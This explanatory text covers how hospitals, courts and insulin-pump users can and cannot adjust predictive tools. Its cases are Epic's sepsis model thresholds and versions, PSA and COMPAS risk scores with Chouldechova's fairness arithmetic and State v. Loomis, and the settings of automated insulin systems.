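Suppose four patients have scores of 8, 5, 3 and 1, and the patients with 8 and 3 develop sepsis. A threshold of 6 catches one sepsis case and gives no false alerts. A threshold of 2 catches both cases but also gives a false alert for the patient who scored 5. No threshold catches both without that false alert, because the patient who scored 5 has a higher score than one of the patients with sepsis.

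A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, with each possible threshold giving a point on the curve. The area under the curve, the AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5. The four patients form four pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without, and the patient with sepsis scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75 whatever the threshold. Only a change in the scores can move the curve, so the hospital's threshold has the same limit as the bank's.

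At Michigan, a threshold of 6 gave a sensitivity of 33 per cent and a false-positive rate of 17 per cent. Epic was right that a higher threshold would have reduced false alerts. But it could not have caught any of the 1,709 missed cases, because any patient whose score reaches a higher threshold has also reached 6, and it would probably have missed more. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but also produced even more alerts. Changing the threshold would not have affected the AUROC of 0.63.

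The 183 patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, so alerts for them could have been valuable. But to find them, staff would have had to respond to alerts in 6,971 stays, or about 38 stays for each of the 183.

### The dispute over the outcome definition

The outcome definition can explain much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures, but the threshold cannot. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said that Epic had trained version 1 on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and had set the onset at the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after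 a clinician had already acted. Singh said that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, not that Epic had calculated wrongly.

*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study that used diagnosis codes, came closer to Epic's range, with an AUROC of 0.73 at five Colorado hospitals. One of the researchers worked for Epic. At a threshold of 5, version 1 of the model caught 66 per cent of cases. But scores reached 5 a median of seven hours after the first lactate test, a blood test clinicians often order when they suspect sepsis. The delay may be partly because the model did not run in the emergency departments.

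The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) reports that version 1 was no more accurate than a coin toss in another Michigan study, which tested it only on data from before patients had received treatment or medical tests. Wong, Currey and colleagues think that using antibiotics as an input may have contributed to version 1's poor results. If an antibiotic prescription raises the score, the alert partly repeats what the prescribing doctor already suspected, and a hospital could not fix this by changing the threshold.

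The same weights also ranked patients much better in some hospitals than in others. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) combined three studies of version 1 in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* and got an average AUROC of 0.65. Across the nine hospitals in one of these studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

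### Version 2 in four health systems

Epic changed the model as well as its advice on thresholds. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that company documents had begun recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it, and that Epic had changed its definition of when sepsis begins. In a statement quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed version 1 and that doctors from leading health organisations had helped it choose the new definition.

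Wong and colleagues' 2026 validation covered 227,091 encounters in four American health systems, all of which had retrained version 2 on their own patients. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers found the threshold at which each would catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases. Precision in the table is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
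| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| False-positive rate at that threshold | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The thresholds range from 14 to 37, so hospitals cannot simply copy one another's settings. If all four used Epic's suggested starting value of 25, Michigan would catch fewer than 60 per cent of its cases and the other three would catch more. A hospital can find the right threshold only by comparing scores with outcomes in its own records.

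Precision also depends on how common sepsis is. MetroHealth had a much lower false-positive rate than Oregon but lower precision, because sepsis was about three and a half times as common among Oregon's patients.

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every threshold in all four systems. Version 1 had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. At 60 per cent sensitivity, its precision was 7 to 14 per cent, compared with 13 to 26 per cent for version 2. Version 2 also depended less on clinicians already noticing the problem. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, version 2's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90.

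This comparison favours version 2 in some ways. The researchers judged both versions by Sepsis-3, the definition used to train version 2, and only version 2 was trained on local patients' data. Staff also saw version 2's alerts during the study, while version 1 ran in the background. An alert may have led a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which would help the patient meet the definition of sepsis and so make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk but note that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after version 2 arrived. The improvement at all four sites is too consistent to dismiss, though its exact size is uncertain.

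The 60 per cent figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers discarded scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because these scores vary too much. This excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. They made up from 10 per cent of sepsis cases at Emory to 30 per cent at Michigan. If these patients count as missed, the alert catches only about 42 per cent of all cases at Michigan with a threshold of 14. No setting in the model can change this, but a hospital could reduce the number of such patients by testing blood sooner.

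### The same scores under three definitions

Mass General Brigham ran version 2 on 198,494 encounters between March and August 2024 without showing the scores to clinicians. Dutta and colleagues then checked the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 is common in research. SEP-1, which the federal government uses to judge hospital quality, requires organ failure and at least two signs of body-wide inflammation. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), designed for public health statistics, requires organ failure and a longer course of antibiotics.

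They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. Random scores would give an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of patients with sepsis, so the last column shows the AUPRC divided by that share.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | Incidence | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC divided by incidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | about 8 |
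| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | about 13 |
| ASE | 3,881 | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | about 6 |

Changing the definition of sepsis moved the curve, which changing the threshold cannot do. It changed which patients counted as having sepsis and when their sepsis began, and so which scores came early enough to count as warnings. The model had the highest AUROC under SEP-1, although Epic had designed it to predict Sepsis-3. Its AUPRC was highest under Sepsis-3, partly because more cases meet that definition.

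A hospital can evaluate the model against any of these definitions, but its choice does not change the scores. A hospital whose managers care most about SEP-1, because the government judges them by it, still has a model trained to predict something else. In this study, this mismatch did little harm to the model's ranking of patients. But fewer than half as many cases met SEP-1 as met Sepsis-3, so a threshold that suits one definition may produce too many alerts for the other.

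The result also depends on which patients the analysis includes. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. It is easier to tell a patient with sepsis from someone with a sprained ankle than from another seriously ill patient. This may also partly explain why MetroHealth and Emory, where most visits lasted only a few hours, had higher AUROCs than Michigan and Oregon.

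### A threshold of 9 in numbers

For Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 gave the best statistical balance between sensitivity and the false-positive rate. At that threshold, sensitivity was 82.4 per cent and the false-positive rate was 19.3 per cent. Applied to the 5,832 patients with sepsis and the 192,662 without, these rates give approximately the following counts.

| | Score reached 9 | Score stayed below 9 | Total |
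|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 4,800 | 1,000 | 5,800 |
| No sepsis | 37,200 | 155,500 | 192,700 |
| Total | 42,000 | 156,500 | 198,500 |

Precision is 4,800 divided by 42,000, or about 11.4 per cent. It is low because the false-positive rate, though it looks moderate, applies to a group 33 times as large as the group with sepsis. If the alerts had been live, staff at the nine hospitals would have had about 250 flagged patients a day, of whom about 29 had sepsis or were about to develop it. The median warning time was 3.4 hours.

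Choosing 9 also involves a value judgement. The Youden index, the method used to choose it, usually gives one percentage point of recall the same weight as one percentage point of false positives. In this population, one point of recall is about 58 patients with sepsis, and one point of false positives is about 1,930 patients without it. Using this method therefore means accepting up to 33 extra false alerts to catch one more case. A hospital with few nurses might reasonably decide that this is too many and choose a higher threshold.

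A hospital can also set different thresholds for different groups of patients. For those admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18, with a recall of 69.4 per cent and a precision of 19.5 per cent. At that threshold, more than a third of these patients would have triggered an alert. No threshold in the study gave a precision above 50 per cent, even at scores that few patients ever reached, so the hospital group could not make the alert right more often than wrong by changing the threshold.

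How many false alerts are worth accepting depends on how much the true alerts help patients, and there is little evidence on this. Dutta and colleagues cite a single study suggesting that alerts based on Epic's model helped patients. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44 per cent lower after one health system introduced the alerts. But the study compared periods before and after the change and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff became more aware of sepsis and recorded more mild cases, the death rate would have fallen even if no more patients had survived.

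### What local retraining adds

Retraining the model locally gives a hospital more control than setting a threshold, because retraining can change how the model ranks patients by risk. A hospital with many cancer patients can refit the model so that abnormal blood results common in cancer count for less. With version 1, it had to accept weights fitted to three other health systems.

It is hard to say how much retraining improves the results. Dutta and colleagues suggest that it may explain why version 2 performed about as well in their hospitals as in Epic's own tests, where its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.88. Models usually do worse outside the places where they were trained. But Tuttle and colleagues tested the global version, without retraining, on 31,951 stays at three other hospitals in the Boston area and found an AUROC of 0.86. The two studies had different patients and measured organ failure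 differently, so comparing them does not show how much retraining adds. The four-system study does not show this either, because all its sites had retrained the model. A hospital could find out by running the global and retrained versions silently on the same patients. Until somebody publishes such a test, nobody can rule out that most of the improvement over version 1 came from Epic's redesign.

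Tuttle and colleagues also found that the method of evaluation can make the model look much better than it does to staff. The figure of 0.86 comes from using only the highest score in the relevant period of each stay. When they tested whether each hour's score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62. At a threshold of 25, precision fell from 14.5 to 4 per cent, or about 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital that looked only at the per-stay figures could badly underestimate how many alerts its nurses would have to handle.

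Hospitals can also mute repeated alerts, but this may make the system worse at predicting sepsis. In the same study, muting alerts for eight hours after each one lowered the average AUROC to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alerts triggered muting that blocked later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis. The figure probably overstates the harm, because an alert nine hours before sepsis counts as false even if it leads a nurse to watch the patient more closely. Wong and colleagues still recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts, though they note it cannot make them more accurate.

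Even after a hospital retrains the model, several faults remain that only Epic can fix. The hospital cannot add doctors' written notes to the 66 features, even if they contain the best early sign of sepsis. It also cannot make the model predict SEP-1 or the cases that its clinicians never recognised. Retraining may also build local habits into the model. If a hospital's doctors rarely order cultures for elderly patients, its records will understate sepsis in that group, and a model trained on those records may give these patients scores that are too low.

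A hospital has a better chance than the bank of noticing the model's faults, because most sepsis cases eventually appear in patients' records, whether or not the model raised an alert. This helps analysts more than bedside staff. A nurse can dismiss a false alert, but when the model misses a case, she has no alert to question and must recognise the sepsis herself. An analyst with several months of scores and outcomes can count the missed cases, then move the threshold, retrain the model or recommend switching it off. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals commonly introduce such tools without this analysis.

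Hospitals have to wait for Epic to fix faults in the design. Version 1 had been in use for about three years when the Michigan study appeared, and Epic released version 2 the following year. Organisations still using version 1 in August 2025 could have removed some of its faults by switching to version 2, but not by changing the threshold.

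## Court risk scores: local cut-offs and fixed definitions

Many American courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again. Judges may see the scores when they decide on release before trial and, in some states, at sentencing. One well-known tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), has a public formula, but the company behind another, COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), treats its formula as a trade secret. Unlike a hospital using Epic's sepsis model, a court cannot refit the learned weights of either tool, but local officials decide what a given score leads to.

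### The Public Safety Assessment

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, developed the PSA, and Kentucky began piloting it in 2013. *Examining the Predictive Validity of the Public Safety Assessment* describes the data behind it, 746,525 cases from more than 300 jurisdictions. The tool predicts three outcomes from nine factors, two of which have variants. The table follows *How the PSA Works* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that now helps courts use the tool.

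| Factor | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | | ✓ | |
| Current violent offence | | | ✓ |
| Current violent offence, aged 20 or younger | | | ✓ |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | | ✓ | |
| Earlier felony conviction | | ✓ | |
| Earlier conviction of either kind | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Earlier violent conviction | | ✓ | ✓ |
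| Missed hearing in the past two years | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | ✓ | | |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | | ✓ | |

Each factor adds points to an outcome's total according to how strongly it predicted that outcome in the data. Published tables convert the totals for missed hearings and new arrests into separate scores from 1 to 6. The total for violent arrests becomes a yes-or-no flag. Utah Courts' *Public Safety Assessment* page links to a guide for working out the scores by hand, so a defence lawyer can check the arithmetic.

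A local team then uses a table called the Release Conditions Matrix to decide what the scores mean in practice. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* recommends that the team include judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police and jail staff. The team draws a grid of at most 36 boxes, with the missed-hearing score on one side and the new-arrest score on the other, and assigns a level of release to each box. A second table lists the conditions for each level, from none to regular check-ins, curfews or electronic monitoring. The matrix does not include detention, because state and federal law determine who is eligible for it and the matrix applies only after a judge has decided to release someone.

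The matrix gives the team more control than the threshold gives the bank. The team can choose a level for each box and add facts the grid ignores. For example, someone with no criminal record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low, so many teams advise judges to consider stricter conditions in such cases. But the team cannot change the scores. If one defendant missed a hearing because she was in hospital and another because he had left the state, the PSA gives both the same points.

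The choice of conditions can greatly affect the results. In the research that APPR summarises, court date reminders improved attendance by roughly 30 to 50 per cent. Two studies found that monitoring people who were already likely to succeed made no difference or worsened results. APPR advises teams to compare scores with local outcomes once the tool is in use and to adjust the matrix. People who stay in jail have no such outcomes to compare, as with the bank's refused applicants.

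### COMPAS

Northpointe, now called equivant, built COMPAS in the late 1990s. According to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's fact sheet *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, the tool has 137 items on criminal history, family, work, housing and attitudes. Staff take some answers from official records and the rest from a questionnaire or interview.

The software combines the relevant answers into a raw score, using weights that Northpointe keeps secret. It then compares this score with the scores of what Northpointe calls a norm group and reports a decile from 1 to 10. A decile of 8 means that the person scored higher than at least 70 per cent but less than 80 per cent of the group. Finally, cut-offs divide the deciles into low, medium and high risk.

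Northpointe's *COMPAS Risk & Need Assessment System* (2012) explains that each agency chooses, with guidance, one of eight comparison groups. Four are for men and four for women, drawn from prison and parole, jail, probation, or a mixture. Suppose a man's raw score is higher than 72 per cent of the male probation group but only 55 per cent of the male prison group. The same answers would place him in decile 8, or high risk, compared with the probation group, and in decile 6, or medium risk, compared with the prison group.

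*Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, a draft report on Wisconsin's use of COMPAS, found a shift of this kind. The state had been using a mixed comparison group of 7,381 assessments made in six other states in 2004 and 2005. Compared with this group, people under community supervision in Wisconsin scored lower and people in its prisons scored higher, because each population differed from the mixture. The draft recommended a comparison group from Wisconsin.

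Agencies can also change the cut-offs between risk levels. By default, deciles 1 to 4 are low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Northpointe suggests that a rural area might treat a violence score of 7 as high, while a city might keep the cut-off at 8 or raise it to 9. A 2012 study by New York's Division of Criminal Justice Services found that police rearrested 16.9 per cent of low-risk people, 32.7 per cent of medium-risk people and 53.8 per cent of high-risk people, so nearly half of those labelled high risk were not rearrested.

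Neither setting changes the order of two people in the same comparison group. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) quotes a warning from the state's corrections department that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision will get a medium or high violence score even if they have never committed a violent offence. An agency that thinks unemployment should not count cannot remove it from the score.

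| | PSA | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Factors and weights | The foundation, which publishes them | Northpointe, which keeps the weights secret |
| Outcome definition | The foundation | Northpointe |
| Comparison group | None; a fixed table converts the points | The agency, from Northpointe's list |
| Cut-offs | Fixed six-point scales | The agency, starting from Northpointe's defaults |
| What a score leads to | The local team, then the judge | The agency or the judge |

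(The COMPAS settings are those of 2012. According to equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes*, the company has since developed a revised version, COMPAS-R Core.)

### Arrests and missed hearings as outcomes

Courts want to know whether a defendant will flee or commit a crime, but their records show only missed hearings and arrests. The PSA counts a failure to appear when someone misses a hearing and the court issues a warrant or takes a similar step. The outcome therefore depends partly on the court, because a missed hearing does not count if the judge simply sets a new date. The definition also does not distinguish between someone who missed the bus and someone who fled.

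Arrest has similar problems. Under the PSA's definition, an arrest counts even if prosecutors later drop the charge, and a crime that never leads to an arrest does not count. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. Supervision can also affect what gets recorded. A Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019) on the COMPAS pretrial scale notes that the study data could have missed felonies by unsupervised defendants outside Kent County.

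The choice to measure an outcome by arrests is easy to overlook when the outcome has a broader name. In 2018, the *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* called the second outcome "new criminal activity". APPR now calls it "new criminal arrest", which is more accurate.

Predicting a different outcome would rank defendants differently. In the PSA, for example, age counts towards the score for a new arrest but not the score for a missed hearing. If the builder predicted convictions instead of arrests, people whose charges were dropped would count as successes, and training would give the factors new weights. How much the ranking changed would depend on how often arrests lead to convictions and for whom. A local team can give missed hearings more influence than arrests in its matrix, but it has no score for convictions.

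### Why equally reliable labels have unequal errors

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among people with no recorded reoffence, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups, meaning that about the same share of high-risk people in each went on to reoffend. Chouldechova showed that both findings could be correct, and that equal reliability made the disparity ProPublica found almost unavoidable.

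Her argument uses four quantities, measured separately for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who are rearrested.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of high-risk people who are rearrested. The sepsis studies call it precision.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of rearrested people whom the tool had labelled low risk.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people not rearrested whom it had labelled high risk.

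In a group of N people, pN are rearrested, and the tool correctly labels pN(1 − FNR) of them high risk. These true positives make up a share PPV of all high-risk labels. For every true positive there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, which gives

false positives = pN(1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who are not rearrested gives Chouldechova's relation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

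Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have the same PPV of 0.6 and the same FNR of 0.4, but base rates of 50 and 30 per cent.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| All high-risk labels | 500 | 300 |
| False positives | 200 | 120 |
| Not rearrested | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | about 17% |

A person who does not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a high-risk label in the first group as in the second, although the label is equally reliable in both. If the base rates differ and the PPVs are equal, the two groups cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR unless the tool makes no mistakes. This follows from arithmetic, so it applies to the PSA and to a judge's intuition as much as to COMPAS.

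In the Broward County data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If positive predictive values and false-negative rates were equal for both groups, this difference in base rates alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Chouldechova's figures, which count deciles above 4 as high risk, imply actual false-positive rates of about 45 per cent for black defendants and 23 per cent for white defendants. The gap is wider because COMPAS also rated a smaller share of black reoffenders than white reoffenders as low risk. When she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds of a false positive were still 1.72 times as high for black defendants.

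### What separate cut-offs can repair

A court could try to narrow the gap by setting a higher cut-off for the group with more false positives. As with the sepsis alert, this only moves the group along its own ROC curve, which reduces false positives but increases missed cases. Chouldechova calculated that matching the two false-positive rates in Broward County while keeping the labels equally reliable would raise the false-negative rate for black defendants to about 70 per cent.

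She suggests that it may sometimes be better to equalise both error rates and accept different PPVs. In the example, the second group could have the first group's error rates of 40 per cent. The tool would then label 180 people correctly and 280 wrongly as high risk. The PPV would fall to 39 per cent, so a high-risk label would mean a lower chance of rearrest in this group than in the first, where the PPV is 60 per cent. A separate cut-off can match one error rate, at least approximately, but it can match both only if the two groups' ROC curves share a point. Choosing cut-offs by race would probably also bring a constitutional challenge on equal protection grounds.

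The harm also depends on what a high-risk label leads to. Chouldechova considers a rule that gives high-risk people a longer penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in their false-positive rates. In the example, the gap is about 7 days if a high-risk label adds 30 days in jail, and less than one day if it adds 3. A local team may therefore reduce the harm more by replacing monitoring with text-message reminders than by searching for better cut-offs, and it does not need to know anyone's race to do so.

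None of these changes can correct the base rate, which depends on the outcome definition. If 600 people in each group of 1,000 commit a crime, but police arrest 500 of them in the first group and 300 in the second, the recorded base rates are 50 and 30 per cent, as in the example. The difference comes entirely from policing, and the 700 people recorded as law-abiding in the second group include 300 who committed a crime. Chouldechova warns that tests of fairness may be misleading if the police catch offenders at different rates in different groups.

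### Other choices that change the result

ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about which measure of fairness to use, and critics also disputed ProPublica's cut-off. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) studies the effect of such choices with a method called multiverse analysis. A researcher lists the decisions involved in building and evaluating a model, including those that developers usually make without discussion, and calculates fairness scores under different combinations to see which decisions affect the scores most. Five decisions with three options each, for instance, give 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 combinations.

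The model in their case study predicts who has public health coverage and does not use court data. They found that the same model could get very different fairness scores depending only on how they evaluated it, so a dishonest builder could make a discriminatory model look fair by choosing a convenient test. The finding does not show how much court scores would vary, but the example above shows the same problem. The two groups have the same PPV, 60 per cent, but very different false-positive rates.

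Two equally accurate models can classify many people differently. If each classifies 70 of 100 people correctly, they can disagree about as many as 60, because the 30 people one gets wrong may all be people the other gets right. In a separate opinion in the Loomis case, Justice Shirley Abrahamson cited a study in which a model with only four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. The two models could still label different people high risk. Where they differ, a defendant's label depends on which model the state bought, and the defendant cannot learn this from a report that contains only one score.

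### State v. Loomis

Eric Loomis challenged the use of such a score in Wisconsin. Prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores in the high-risk range on all three scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

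Loomis could see his scores and 21 of the questions and answers behind them, including an entry for 12 earlier arrests. He could not see how COMPAS weighted the answers or turned them into scores. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the court did not know which state's population COMPAS had compared him with. The two sides also disagreed about how the software used his sex, and could not settle the question because the method was secret.

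The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016 without requiring Northpointe to disclose anything. Instead, it restricted how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can safely remain in the community. Judges must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Each report must also warn them that:

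- the company keeps the weighting secret;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need regular updating;
- Northpointe designed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

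The court gave several reasons for this approach. Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could correct wrong answers or argue that other facts made the score misleading. Without research-based tools, many decisions rest on a judge's intuition. A complete ban would also harm some defendants, because a low score can help them avoid prison. The court expected the warnings to change as new evidence appeared.

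The main weakness is that every defendant's report carries the same warnings, so a judge learns that a score may be wrong, but not whether this one is too high or by how much. Checking the answers does not solve this, because the model may still give too much weight to a correct figure of 12 arrests. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the judge has full causal power, because he can ignore the score, but very little epistemic access. The rule about independent reasons is also hard to enforce, because nobody can test the sentencing judge's claim that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

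Even the justices had trouble understanding COMPAS. Abrahamson wrote that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how it worked and got few answers, yet had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief. She wanted judges to explain the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. That would probably improve their reasoning, but they cannot assess weights they have not seen. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that a judge may consider COMPAS but not rely on it, though it is hard to check which a judge has done.

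European law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, but Loomis had to argue from due process. Full disclosure, as with the PSA, would have let his expert change one answer at a time and see how the score changed. Disclosure would not have changed the outcome definition or shown which crimes had gone unrecorded. The study of the four-fact model suggests, though, that a court might get similar accuracy from a fully disclosed tool.

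### How often people override the scores

The court relied on judges to depart from a score when the facts called for it. There is little evidence on how often they do so. APPR's guide cites one study in which judges usually followed a release matrix, but does not give the percentage. Northpointe expects staff to override COMPAS in 8 to 15 per cent of cases, and Wisconsin's corrections department expects disagreement in about 10 per cent. Both figures are predictions about staff and do not measure how often judges depart from a score.

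Overrides at these rates could correct only some of the errors. In the group with a base rate of 50 per cent, the tool wrongly labels 200 people high risk and misses another 200 who are later rearrested. If officials override 10 per cent of the 1,000 labels and change only wrong ones, they correct 100 of these 400 errors. In practice they will also change some correct labels.

More overrides would not necessarily help. Chouldechova cites a large body of research in which statistical tools tend to be more accurate than professional judgement. APPR advises courts to limit exceptions, because too many make decisions inconsistent. A judge has a good reason to depart from the score when they know something relevant that the tool leaves out, such as that a defendant missed a hearing because they were in hospital. To learn whether overrides improve decisions overall, a court would have to compare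 them with what the released defendants later did.

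## Insulin pumps that leave the user few settings by design

Automated insulin systems give users very different amounts of control. Someone who wears an iLet insulin pump cannot change the size of any dose it calculates. Beta Bionics, the American company that makes the iLet, deliberately left out almost every setting. Other makers kept more settings, and some people with diabetes build their own systems from public code.

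### The loop from sensor to dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin lets glucose rise and may cause the body to produce dangerous acids (diabetic ketoacidosis). Too much makes glucose fall too low (hypoglycaemia), which can cause seizures, coma or death.

An automated insulin delivery system has a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump, and a program that calculates the doses. Every five minutes, the program reads the sensor, predicts where glucose is heading, compares the prediction with a target, and adjusts how much insulin the pump gives. It must also track the insulin already given, because a dose keeps working for hours.

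Conventional pump treatment uses four numbers that doctors and patients work out together. The basal rate is the steady background supply of insulin, in units per hour. The correction factor is how far one unit lowers glucose, and the carbohydrate ratio is how many grams of carbohydrate one unit covers. Active insulin time is how long a dose keeps working. Builders of automated systems must decide which of these users can change.

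### What each system lets the user set

The table combines the Association of Diabetes Care & Education Specialists' comparison of commercial pumps (ADCES, 2026) with the US Food and Drug Administration's clearance summary for the iLet (FDA, 2023). The last row describes AndroidAPS, a free smartphone program. Glucose targets are in milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), and doctors usually want levels between 70 and 180.

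| System | Target while automation is on | Other settings that affect automated doses | Can the user change a suggested meal dose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLet | 110, 120 or 130; up to two a day | None, after body weight at the start | No |
| Omnipod 5 | 110 to 150 in steps of 10, and 100 in the US; can vary over the day | None | Yes |
| MiniMed 780G | 100, 110 or 120; one for the whole day | Active insulin time; automatic corrections on or off | No |
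| Control-IQ (t:slim X2 and Mobi pumps) | Fixed range of 112.5 to 160, with other ranges for sleep and exercise | Basal rates, correction factor | Yes |
| twiist | Any range between 87 and 180; can vary over the day | Basal rates, maximum basal rate | Yes |
| AndroidAPS | The user's choice | Personal settings, and the code itself | Yes |

The number of settings on a pump's screen can also be misleading, because some may work only when the automation is off. According to the FDA's summary of the 2020 version of Control-IQ, users could choose any target from 70 to 250 for each of 16 periods of the day, but turning on the automation replaced all of these with a single target of 110.

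The iLet has no basal rates, correction factors or carbohydrate ratios to enter. Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System HCP Guide*, written for clinicians, describes the glucose target as the only setting anyone can change. At meals, the user chooses breakfast, lunch or dinner and reports the carbohydrate content as "usual for me", "more" or "less". The iLet estimates the dose from what it has learned about that person's meals and gives about three-quarters of it at once.

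These meal reports are case data, but users can also use them to influence the pump's dosing. Someone with high glucose might try to get more insulin by announcing a meal that they are not eating. ADCES warns that this disrupts the iLet's learning and makes hypoglycaemia more likely, and gives similar advice about entering "fake carbs" on the MiniMed 780G. Beta Bionics' *iLet Follow-Up Visit Guide* says that choosing the wrong meal size may help for a while but can lead to poor adaptation. The self-employed loan applicant gained from a corrected income figure because the new figure was true and the bank's model did not learn from it, whereas a false meal report changes how the iLet treats real meals later.

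Open-source systems let users change the most. OpenAPS, which began in 2015, has no manufacturer, and each user has to build and set it up, as *Efficient Closed Loop Simulation of Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) explains. AndroidAPS and Loop brought its functions to smartphones. Users of these systems who know how to program can redesign the algorithm, but many others depend on the choices of volunteer programmers. The twiist, a commercial pump with a fixed set of options, now also runs a version of Loop.

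### Assumptions that stay inside the pump

Each commercial system has a built-in period over which it predicts glucose, which ADCES gives as 30 minutes for Control-IQ, 60 minutes for Omnipod 5 and six hours for twiist. The systems also adapt at different speeds. The MiniMed 780G recalculates its background rate every midnight from the user's total daily insulin, and Omnipod 5 does so whenever the user changes the disposable pod. The iLet adapts continually. Its users cannot make it adapt faster after an illness or ignore an unusual week, though ADCES advises them to eat mostly "usual" meals during the first week so that it learns from typical ones.

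Dose limits are also built in. Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System User Guide* (2025) gives a maximum of 3 units for each sensor-based dose, given every five minutes, 24 units for a meal and 30 units in total at any one time. When glucose falls to 60 mg/dL or below, the program stops all doses except those for meals.

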